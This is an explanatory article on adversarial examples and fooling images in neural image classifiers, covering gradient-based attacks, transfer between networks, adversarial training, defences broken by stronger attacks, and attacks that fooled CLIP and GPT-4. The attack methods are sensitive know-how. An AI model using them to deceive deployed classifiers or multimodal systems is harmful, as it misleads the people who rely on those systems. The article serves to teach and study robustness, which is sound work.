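# Misclassified images and the reliability of neural networks

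## How a neural network assigns a label to an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a list, such as "panda", "school bus" or "rifle". Since about 2012 the leading classifiers have been artificial neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote for each kind of object. They label ordinary photographs with high average accuracy, but they also make errors that no person would make, such as calling a panda a gibbon after a change to the picture too small to see. Computer scientists have studied such errors for more than a decade. Philosophers now study them too, because neural networks also serve as models of how a mind might work.

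### An image as a point

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the intensity of red, green and blue. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used this input size in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), and many later networks kept it. Because photographs vary in shape, they first shrank each one and cut out its central square, so the network's label strictly applies only to that square.

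Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. In the same way, 150,528 numbers fix a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Nobody can draw this space, but distance in it follows the same rules. It is called the input space, and it has one dimension for each colour value of each pixel. Every possible image is one point in it, and altering an image moves its point. Photographs of real things take up a tiny share of the space, and an image picked at random from it almost always looks like television static.

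### From layers to scores to confidences

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In the 2012 network that function is max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input.

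Krizhevsky and colleagues built a network with eight layers with weights, about 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning each unit takes its input from a small window, and the same set of weights, called a filter, applies at every position in the picture. In the first layer, the window is 11 by 11 pixels, or 363 values, and there are 96 filters. In an idealised account, early filters respond to edges, and later layers combine edges into lines, lines into shapes and shapes into objects. In the last three layers, every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. The final layer has 1,000 units, one for each label.

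The number that the final layer produces for a label is that label's score. Write f_i(x) for the score of label i on image x. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. Scores have no fixed scale and can be negative, so a last step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

With three labels and scores of 5, 3 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (they add up to more than 1 because of rounding). The probability of the chosen label, here 0.87, is the network's confidence.

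The probabilities must add up to 1 over the labels on the list, so a picture of nothing on the list still receives one of those labels, unless the designers added one for "none of these". The formula also doesn't guarantee that labels given 87% confidence are right 87% of the time. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives typical confidence figures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. On test images that they label correctly, ordinary networks often give 95% confidence or more, while networks trained to withstand small alterations to images give 60% to 70%.

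### The decision boundary

Somewhere between the images that a network labels "cat" and those it labels "dog" lie images on which the two labels tie. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the decision boundary between labels i and j as the set of all points x where

f_i(x) = f_j(x).

Labels i and j have equal scores at the boundary between them. Label i scores higher on one side and label j on the other. When there are more than two labels, crossing this boundary changes the network's answer only if no third label scores higher than both.

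A made-up classifier for grey pictures of two pixels illustrates how a network assigns a label. Let x₁ be the brightness of the left pixel and x₂ that of the right, each between 0 and 1, so that the input space is a square. The label "left-lit" has score 6x₁, "right-lit" has score 6x₂, and the classifier chooses the label with the higher score. The scores tie where x₁ = x₂, so the boundary between the labels is a diagonal of the square. The picture (0.8, 0.3) has scores of 4.8 and 1.8, which softmax turns into 95% confidence in "left-lit". Darkening the left pixel by 0.25 and brightening the right one by 0.25 moves the picture to (0.55, 0.55), which is on the boundary. Any further change in the same direction switches the label to "right-lit".

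Multiplying both scores by ten leaves the diagonal boundary where it was, so every picture keeps its label, but the confidences change. The picture (0.55, 0.45), whose two greys are nearly equal, lies right beside the boundary, yet the confidence of its "left-lit" label rises from 65% to 99.8%. A network can therefore assign a label with near-certain confidence to an image that a slight change would move into another class.

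In a real network, the boundary between labels is a curved surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. With 1,000 labels, there are 499,500 pairs that could tie for the highest score. The network's weights determine the shape of the boundary, which no programmer draws by hand.

### Measuring the size of a change

To call a change small, one needs a measure of distance between the altered image and the original. Two are in common use.

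| Measure | How to compute it | Two-pixel example above |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value (L∞) | the biggest of the individual changes, ignoring sign | 0.25 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | square every change, add the squares, take the square root | √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35 |

For CIFAR-10 the usual limit on the largest change is 8/255, as Salvatore and colleagues note, which means eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If every one of them changes by the full 8/255, the straight-line distance is

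√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

Turning a single pixel from black to white gives almost the same straight-line distance, √3 ≈ 1.73, because its three colour values each change by 1. But the largest change to any value is then 1 instead of 0.03, and the altered pixel may be easy to see. Neither the straight-line distance nor the largest change measures how noticeable an alteration is to people.

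Straight-line distances also grow with the number of pixels, so they mean little unless the size of the image is given. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 picture by the same 8/255 produces a distance of about 12. Two photographs from ImageNet, the large collection on which Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network, are typically about 130 apart, according to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. The maximum distance between two pictures of that size is about 388.

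### Training, and what a test score measures

ImageNet holds over 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Its best-known subset, used for an annual contest, has 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A new network starts with random weights, so its labels are no better than guesses. Training then repeats one step many times. The network processes a batch of labelled images (128 at a time in the 2012 work), and a formula called the loss measures how bad the outputs are. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave the correct label. It is about 0.05 if that probability was 95% and 4.6 if it was 1%.

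The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. Gradient descent uses it to change every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the same calculation works with the weights fixed and the pixels allowed to vary. It then gives the direction in input space along which an image's loss rises fastest, which makes the network's errors easy to find.

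Good results on the training images are weak evidence that a network will label new images correctly, because a deep network has enough adjustable weights to memorise a large collection even when the labels are random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this finding as a warning. Researchers therefore keep some images out of training and report test accuracy, the share of those images that the network labels correctly. On the contest's 2010 test images, the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues gave the wrong top label for 37.5%, and for 17.0% the correct label was not among its five most probable. That was a large advance at the time, and later networks have made far fewer errors.

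Test accuracy is an average over images gathered in the same way as the training images. It predicts accuracy on more images of that kind fairly well, but it gives almost no information about the rest of input space, which contains nearly all possible images. With 256 levels for each color value, the number of possible CIFAR-10 images has about 7,400 digits, while the standard test set contains 10,000 images.

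Even a small change to a test image can produce a picture of a kind that the test score doesn't cover. Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the smallest change that would move each one across a boundary. They used the results to calculate how an ordinary network's accuracy falls as the permitted straight-line distance from the original image grows. Accuracy was 95.25% on unaltered images, 51.43% at a distance of 0.1, 1.91% at 0.25 and zero at 0.5. Spread evenly over the picture, a distance of 0.5 is a little over two brightness steps per value. The altered pictures look like test images to a person, but ordinary photography would hardly ever produce them, so the test score included none of them.

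A neural network can score perfectly on a very large test even when the boundary between its labels is in the wrong place. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an example from an artificial problem that Justin Gilmer and colleagues devised. Their network had to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million new points. Its boundary should have run between the spheres, but along most axes it passed inside the smaller one or outside the larger one. The network also mislabelled some points on the spheres themselves, but these were too rare for random testing to find.

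### Labels written as text

Unlike the networks described so far, CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of labels. It is a vision-language model, which means it takes both images and text. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another part turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training on pictures with captions makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption match. To classify a photograph, a user compares its list with the lists for "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a truck" and so on, and picks the closest. Other vision-language models answer questions about an image in words, and the label is whatever name the answer contains.

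The similarity between picture and sentence replaces the score, but it is only slightly higher for ordinary images than for noise. Salvatore and colleagues report that ordinary images reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a loose description such as "an image of a cat", while pure noise reaches about 0.25.

### Connectionist and symbolic systems

All these networks are connectionist systems, meaning that their behaviour comes from many simple connected units with learned weights. Connectionism is a movement in cognitive science that uses such networks to explain mental abilities. Its rival, in both the study of the mind and engineering, is the symbolic approach, in which a program manipulates human-readable symbols according to explicit rules. A symbolic program for recognising tigers might contain the rule that a tiger is a large feline with black and orange stripes, which a programmer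 could find and correct after seeing a white tiger. A trained network has no single line that corresponds to "tiger", because whatever it has learned about tigers is spread over millions of weights. Some designs combine the two approaches, and some connectionists think that the brain's network carries out symbolic processing at a higher level of description.

Connectionists have claimed two advantages for neural networks that bear on misclassified images. One is simplicity, since every unit does much the same elementary sum and a general learning procedure sets the connection weights. The other is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls graceful degradation. Noise in the input or the loss of some units makes a network's response somewhat less accurate but still appropriate, whereas a conventional program may fail completely. When an invisible change to an image of a panda makes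 a network label it a gibbon, that does not look like graceful degradation. But it is not a direct counterexample, because someone chose the change to cause an error, and the original claim was about noise and damage.

A classifier may fail on images built to fool it yet work on the images it will meet in use, so people disagree about how much these failures matter. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that they matter because some systems do meet hostile inputs and because, even where none are expected, the errors show how poorly people understand what the network has learned. For example, the images that a network labels "bird" may include many obvious non-birds. Philosophers have a related worry. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes sceptics who see deep networks as black boxes whose workings people cannot follow, however well the networks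 perform in science and industry. Whether bizarre errors count against calling connectionist systems simple or reliable may depend on what one means by "simple" and "reliable".

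## The panda labelled a gibbon after a change too small to see

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon in 2014, but researchers had found such images a year earlier. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a neural network mislabel every picture they tried by changing it so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They had expected a network that recognises objects well to give nearly identical pictures the same label, because a tiny change can't turn a dog into a truck.

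### The search for the smallest change

The group treated the search for such a picture as a mathematical problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network choose l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line distance between the altered image and the original. Finding the exact minimum is usually too hard, so they used an approximate search.

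"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that small changes to randomly chosen photographs made the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues label them "ostrich", although people could see no ostrich in them. Over 64 images, the average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that the pattern of a change matters far more than its size when they tested MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits almost unreadable to people, yet about half of them still received the correct label.

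The group suggested that adversarial examples occupy countless tiny pockets of input space, which would explain how a network could do well on test images and still fail on images very close to them. A test image would almost never fall into a pocket by chance, but almost every test image would have one nearby, much as there is a fraction near every number on a line.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also gives an upper limit on how much each layer of the 2012 network could magnify the difference between two inputs. The limits for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps. A limit this large doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, because the real magnification may be much lower, but a small limit would have ruled them out.

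### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether errors of this kind were an accident of one training run. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three small networks. Network A learned from one half. The second network learned from the same half but had layers of different sizes, and the third had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. The researchers then altered test images to fool A and gave them to all three networks. The table lists the share of these images that each network mislabelled.

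| Network labelling the images | Smallest changes that fool A (about 0.06) | Same changes enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different layer sizes, same training images | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, different training images | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly to the network trained on different images. This is expected, because such a change moves an image only just past A's decision boundary, and the other network's boundary is in a slightly different place. After the group enlarged the changes, that network mislabelled 43% of the images, about 16 times as many as with random noise of the same size. The two networks had no training images in common, so the errors must come partly from something they do share, such as the task or the training method.

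Transfer also matters for security, because an attacker without access to a classifier's weights can often fool it with images that fool a substitute the attacker has trained.

### The panda and the gibbon

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the panda example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a large network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered every colour value by 0.007, which in GoogLeNet's units is about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. The altered photograph looked the same to people, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

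The pattern added to the panda image contains no picture of a gibbon. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern by itself "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

The method needed much less computation than the 2013 search. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then uses only the sign of each entry to move every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, one type of network mislabelled 89.4% of the test images after changes of 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read the digits easily. A similar network for CIFAR-10 mislabelled about 87% after changes of 0.1.

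### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea of tiny pockets and proposed that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Suppose that a label's score is just the sum of each input value multiplied by a weight, written w·x. Adding a change η to the image gives

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the score shifts by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest possible shift comes from raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score then rises by

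ε × m × n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and every value changes by 0.007, each value contributes 0.00007 to the size of the shift. If all the contributions have the same sign, they add up to 150,528 × 0.00007 ≈ 10.5. If the direction of each change is random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the shift is typically about √150,528 × 0.00007 ≈ 0.03.

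| Number of inputs (n) | Shift from aligned changes | Typical shift from random changes | Ratio (√n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00014 | 0.0001 | 1.4 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.2 | 0.004 | 55 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 10.5 | 0.03 | 388 |

A shift of 10.5 is enormous once the softmax has turned scores into probabilities. A label with a probability of 0.1% would rise to about 97% if the other scores stayed the same. A shift of 0.03 would leave it at about 0.1%. Both changes have exactly the same size, whether one measures the largest change to any value or the straight-line distance, so a test with random noise says almost nothing about the worst case. (The weights here are invented, and the table does not mean that networks for small images are safer, because their weights may be larger.)

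Real networks are more complicated than a single weighted sum, but many use the function max(0, x), which consists of two straight pieces. Designers choose such functions because they make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these functions make networks linear enough for the same arithmetic to apply. In their experiments, the scores changed along nearly straight lines as the alteration grew. The wrong labels also held over a wide range of sizes, which would not happen if the misclassified images lay only in small pockets.

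Their account would also explain why images that fool one network often fool others. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same weighted sum, a change aligned with the weights of one will roughly align with the weights of the others. To test this, they gave a linear classifier images that had fooled a deep network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A very different kind of classifier, which responds only to inputs close to stored examples, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. The group accepted that linearity leaves some of the shared mistakes unexplained. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports later tests that count against part of the argument, because they found that networks are unusually non-linear in the directions that fool them. A rival account attributes the mistakes to non-robust features,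 which are patterns that help to predict the label but that an invisible change can reverse.

Based on the arithmetic, some obvious remedies should fail. Training on images with random noise should help little, because random changes barely move the scores. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way still mislabelled 86.2% of the altered digits. Averaging the outputs of twelve separately trained networks did no better, with an error rate of 91.1% when the group designed the changes to fool all twelve together.

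The classifier based on stored examples gave more sensible results. It mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong labels was only 1.2%. However, it handles ordinary variation among images poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper versions of it well. They concluded that networks that are easy to train are also easy to fool.

### Training on altered images

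Adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images with their correct labels, is the remedy that has lasted. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and altered digits equal weight in the loss, and kept producing new altered digits as the network changed during training. The network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4%.

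Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its standard mathematical form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss as small as possible:

min over θ of the average over training pairs (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

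Here y is the correct label of image x, δ is a change, and S is the set of permitted changes, such as those that alter no pixel value by more than 8/255. The inner maximisation finds the permitted change that gives the current network the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If this worst-case loss were close to zero for an image, no permitted change could make the network mislabel it.

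Neither problem has an exact solution for a real network. For the maximisation, Mądry and colleagues changed the image in several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and brought it back within the permitted limit after each step. To see whether this misses much worse changes, they repeated the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The searches ended at many different altered images with very similar losses. The similarity is evidence that much worse changes are rare or hard to find by following gradients, but it can't rule them out.

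Networks trained only on the one-step changes of 2014, at the larger permitted sizes, learned to recognise those changes but had no resistance to the ones found by the stronger, several-step search. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the stronger search, networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label. Robustness takes a larger network because the boundary between labels has to stay clear of the whole box of permitted changes around each training image, which requires a more complicated shape than separating the images alone.

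On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, their adversarially trained network correctly labelled 87.3% of ordinary test images and 45.8% of images altered by their strongest attack. (An attack is any method for finding altered images that a network mislabels.) The same type of network reached 95.2% on ordinary images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on those images by about eight percentage points.

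### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy should be the share of test images that keep their correct label under every permitted change. We can calculate it for the earlier two-pixel classifier, which labels an image according to which pixel is brighter. If each pixel may change by at most 0.1, the brightness gap can shrink by at most 0.2, so every correctly labelled image with a larger gap keeps its label.

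Nobody can test every permitted change to a photograph, so researchers run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is not safe, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is, because a better attack might succeed. The count can therefore only stay the same or fall as researchers add attacks, and the true number of safe images may be lower still.

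The CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues became less accurate as the attack took more steps, falling from 56.1% against one step to 50.0% against seven and 45.8% against twenty. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, now lists its accuracy under attack as 44.04%.

Proving that no permitted change can alter an image's label gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Such proofs have been hard to obtain for accurate networks. RobustBench lists one small network from 2020 with a measured robust accuracy of 32.64% and a proven lower bound of 32.24%, so the true value lies between the two. But that network labels only 44.73% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

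### Defences that failed under better tests

Many defences have looked strong only because the attacks on them were weak. Defensive distillation, an early example, was reported to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defence.

The usual cause is gradient masking. An attack that follows the gradient works only if the gradient points roughly towards a nearby wrong label. A defence can spoil the gradient, for example by adding randomness or making the loss almost flat, without moving the decision boundary away from the images. The attack then fails even though the adversarial examples still exist.

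Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up the RobustBench leaderboard to make such mistakes less common. It tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the network's gradients while others use only its outputs. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies below 2%, and one of them scores zero, the same as a network with no defence. Because designers may fit a defence to any fixed test, Croce and colleagues also invite people to submit attacks tailored to particular networks. One such attack lowered the score of a network that uses differential equations from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20%.

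In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) of Google DeepMind reasoned that the human eye never receives a single fixed picture, because it moves constantly and its resolution varies across the visual field. Their classifier takes four copies of each CIFAR-10 image, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because when an image of a dog is altered so that the final layer predicts "car", the earlier layers often still predict "dog". To combine the predictions, it discards the highest score for each label and uses a lower-ranked one, so that one fooled layer can't determine the final label.

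Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, well above the best results of the time. Encouragingly, when they altered an image to make the classifier choose a particular label, the changes looked to people like features of that class, whereas the changes that fool ordinary networks look like noise.

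Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. To test the original attack, they first modified the classifier so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time. They then built attacks that allowed for the randomness and avoided the unusual rule for combining predictions.

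| CIFAR-10 test of the 2024 defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Longer gradient search | 54.0% |
| Search on a copy that simply averages the predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| Further adjustments | 11.3% |

Zhang and colleagues reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.9% under AutoAttack to about 14%, using only known techniques carefully adapted to the defence. They also concluded that changes that make sense to people do not guarantee robustness. They did not test the highest-scoring versions, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those networks or their training code.

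A bug in the first version of the critics' report allowed changes ten times larger than the limit, which made the defence look even weaker than it was. Fort found the bug, and the critics thanked him in the corrected report.

### Current levels and the effect of scale

The highest figures confirmed by this kind of testing come from adversarial training with larger networks and far more images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now add others made by image-generating programs. The table gives RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026, with a limit of 8/255.

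| Network | Artificial training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust networks lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images in 2017 and now lose about one. This comparison understates the current loss, because the leading robust network is much larger than the undefended one in the table. One combination of an ordinary and a robust network reaches 95.19% accuracy on ordinary images and 69.71% robust accuracy.

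Scale has helped, but it has not closed the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy. The leading network still loses 20 points when an attacker may change each value by 8/255, and its robust accuracy remained the highest on the list almost two years after publication. A smaller network that also learned from 300 million artificial images reaches 71.59% robust accuracy, so greater size accounts for perhaps two points. The quality of the artificial images seems to matter as well as their number. The 2021 and 2023 networks in the table have the same design, but the later one did better with half as many artificial images, made by a better generator.

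The gap is wider on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the top network on RobustBench labels 75.22% of ordinary images correctly and 42.66% of altered ones at the same limit. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is only 4/255, strong adversarially trained networks label roughly half of the altered test images correctly. Some of the remaining errors may be excusable, since changes that fool the most robust networks sometimes alter what people see too.

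The choice of limit also affects what the scores mean. At a straight-line distance of 0.5, the ordinary network of Paiton and colleagues got every image wrong, but the leading network on the 2020 RobustBench list already had 80.53% robust accuracy. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the 8/255 attacks are unrealistically strong, because simple programs can detect the altered images almost every time and could block them. This is a fair objection to treating the scores as forecasts of real attacks. But Fort and Lakshminarayanan point out that attackers can also fool otherwise reliable detectors of unusual images, so it is a less convincing reason to stop worrying.

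Vision-language models are also vulnerable, although they learn from far larger datasets than any network in the table. Fort and Lakshminarayanan could alter an image so that CLIP matched it to a description they had chosen, and some of their altered images also fooled large vision-language models, including GPT-4. Errors still carried over from one model to another, even though these models had learned from different data and for a different purpose than the small digit networks of 2013. However, GPT-4 is several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about how often the same images would fool the models of 2026.

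## Noise labelled as an animal with near-certainty

The altered panda still looks like a panda, but networks can also confidently label images that people can't recognise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune called these "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They produced coloured static that a network labelled "cheetah" and an orange and blue pattern that it labelled "starfish", both with at least 99.6% confidence.

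### Breeding images by selection

The group used an evolutionary algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. For each label, the program stores the image that has received the highest confidence so far. At each step it copies one stored image, changes the copy at random and runs it through the network. If the network gives the copy a higher confidence for some label than it gave that label's stored image, the copy replaces the stored image. One run covers all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

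Nguyen and colleagues stored the images in two ways. The direct encoding stores and changes each pixel value independently, which produces static. The indirect encoding stores a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. This network combines functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so one change affects many pixels and the pictures tend to have symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used this encoding to breed pictures that both people and networks could recognise, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their search would produce such pictures too.

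"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" tested a close copy of Krizhevsky and colleagues' 2012 network, as well as LeNet, a small network that misreads fewer than 1% of MNIST digits.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| 2012 design (ImageNet) | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
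| 2012 design (ImageNet) | indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The search found static that the ImageNet network classified with at least 99% confidence for only 45 labels, so the "cheetah" is an exception. Regular patterns fooled the network for most labels. Following the gradient from a nearly blank image also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

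Many of the regular patterns contain a fragment of the object. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. A fooling image needs only the features that separate one label from the rest. Erasing some of the repeated elements often lowered the network's confidence a little, which suggests that the network responded to local patterns more than to the overall arrangement.

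Images evolved to receive cat and dog labels reached lower confidences. One possible reason is that ImageNet has many breeds, so a pattern with dog-like features raises the scores of several breeds at once, and the softmax splits the probability among them. Another is that the network was trained on more pictures of cats and dogs than of other things.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the images fooled other networks. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved to fool either one, but both had at least 99% confidence in only 6%. Networks of different designs gave the same label to roughly a fifth. With 1,000 possible labels, agreement by chance would be far rarer, so these networks share part of the error. The extreme confidence, however, is mostly specific to the network used in the search.

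### Adding a label for fooling images

Training the digit network to recognise fooling images did not stop new ones from fooling it. The group added 6,000 fooling images to the training set under an eleventh label, trained a new network, bred images that fooled it, added some of those, and repeated the process. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found unrecognisable pictures that the newest network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

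The ImageNet network improved much more. After one round of training with 9,000 fooling images, the median confidence the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspected that regular patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. To see what the new network had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, and it labelled 45 of them "fooling image". It had learned the style of the encoding, so the lower confidence doesn't show that it would reject other kinds of meaningless images.

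### Why the confidence is so high

A classifier trained only to separate labels estimates how probable each label is for a given image, but not how probable the image itself is. Its decision boundaries divide the whole input space, although the training images occupy only a tiny part of it. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a picture can therefore lie deep inside the "starfish" region while being far from every photograph of a starfish. They thought a generative model, which also estimates how probable the image is, might be harder to fool, but later researchers found generative models can also rate unfamiliar images as likely.

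Softmax has no "none of these" option, so static must receive some label. That alone doesn't explain the certainty, because a network with ten labels could give each of them 10%. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network can't keep its confidence low everywhere. A network built from ReLU, the function max(0, x), splits the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a weighted sum of the pixel values.

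Suppose that we multiply every value of an image x by a growing number α. The point moves outwards in a straight line, which can cross each region only once, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the score of label k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k·x) + a_k

where v_k holds the weights for that region and a_k is a constant. The gap between the highest score and any other grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the top label approaches 1. The theorem covers almost every starting image, provided that no two labels have identical weights in the region.

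The earlier two-pixel classifier, with scores 6x₁ and 6x₂, labels the dark picture (0.2, 0.1) "left-lit" with 65% confidence. Making the picture five times brighter gives (1, 0.5) and raises the confidence to 95%. At ten times the original brightness, the confidence would be 99.8%, but (2, 1) is not a picture because no pixel can be brighter than 1.

The theorem has the same limitation. It assumes that input values can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, so it doesn't prove that any valid image will receive near-certain confidence. To test valid images, the group brightened random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, then cut every value back to the permitted range. The confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

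They also tried two kinds of training that penalise high confidence on noise. One used the noise images unchanged. The other, modelled on adversarial training, searched near each noise image for the image that the network classified with the highest confidence, and penalised its confidence on that one. The table gives the average confidence of CIFAR-10 networks.

| Images | Ordinary training | Penalty on noise | Penalty on worst nearby noise |
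|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The second method almost eliminated false certainty about noise without lowering test accuracy, so ordinary networks don't need that certainty to classify images accurately. The method made no difference for photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much like the training images but show objects that are not among the ten labels. Hein and colleagues also proved that a classifier based on stored examples gives all labels nearly equal confidence when an input is far from its training data, so the problem doesn't affect every classifier.

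### The size of the region labelled "cat"

These experiments show that confident regions reach far beyond ordinary photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure how far in their March 2026 preprint, a paper released before peer review. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a label c as the set of all images that it assigns to c with high confidence:

PM(c) = { x in [0,1]^D : p_c(x) > 0.9 }

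Here D is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The procedure for sampling the set starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the probability of class c, keeping all values between 0 and 1. It stops when the probability passes 0.9, and is repeated for up to a million starting images.

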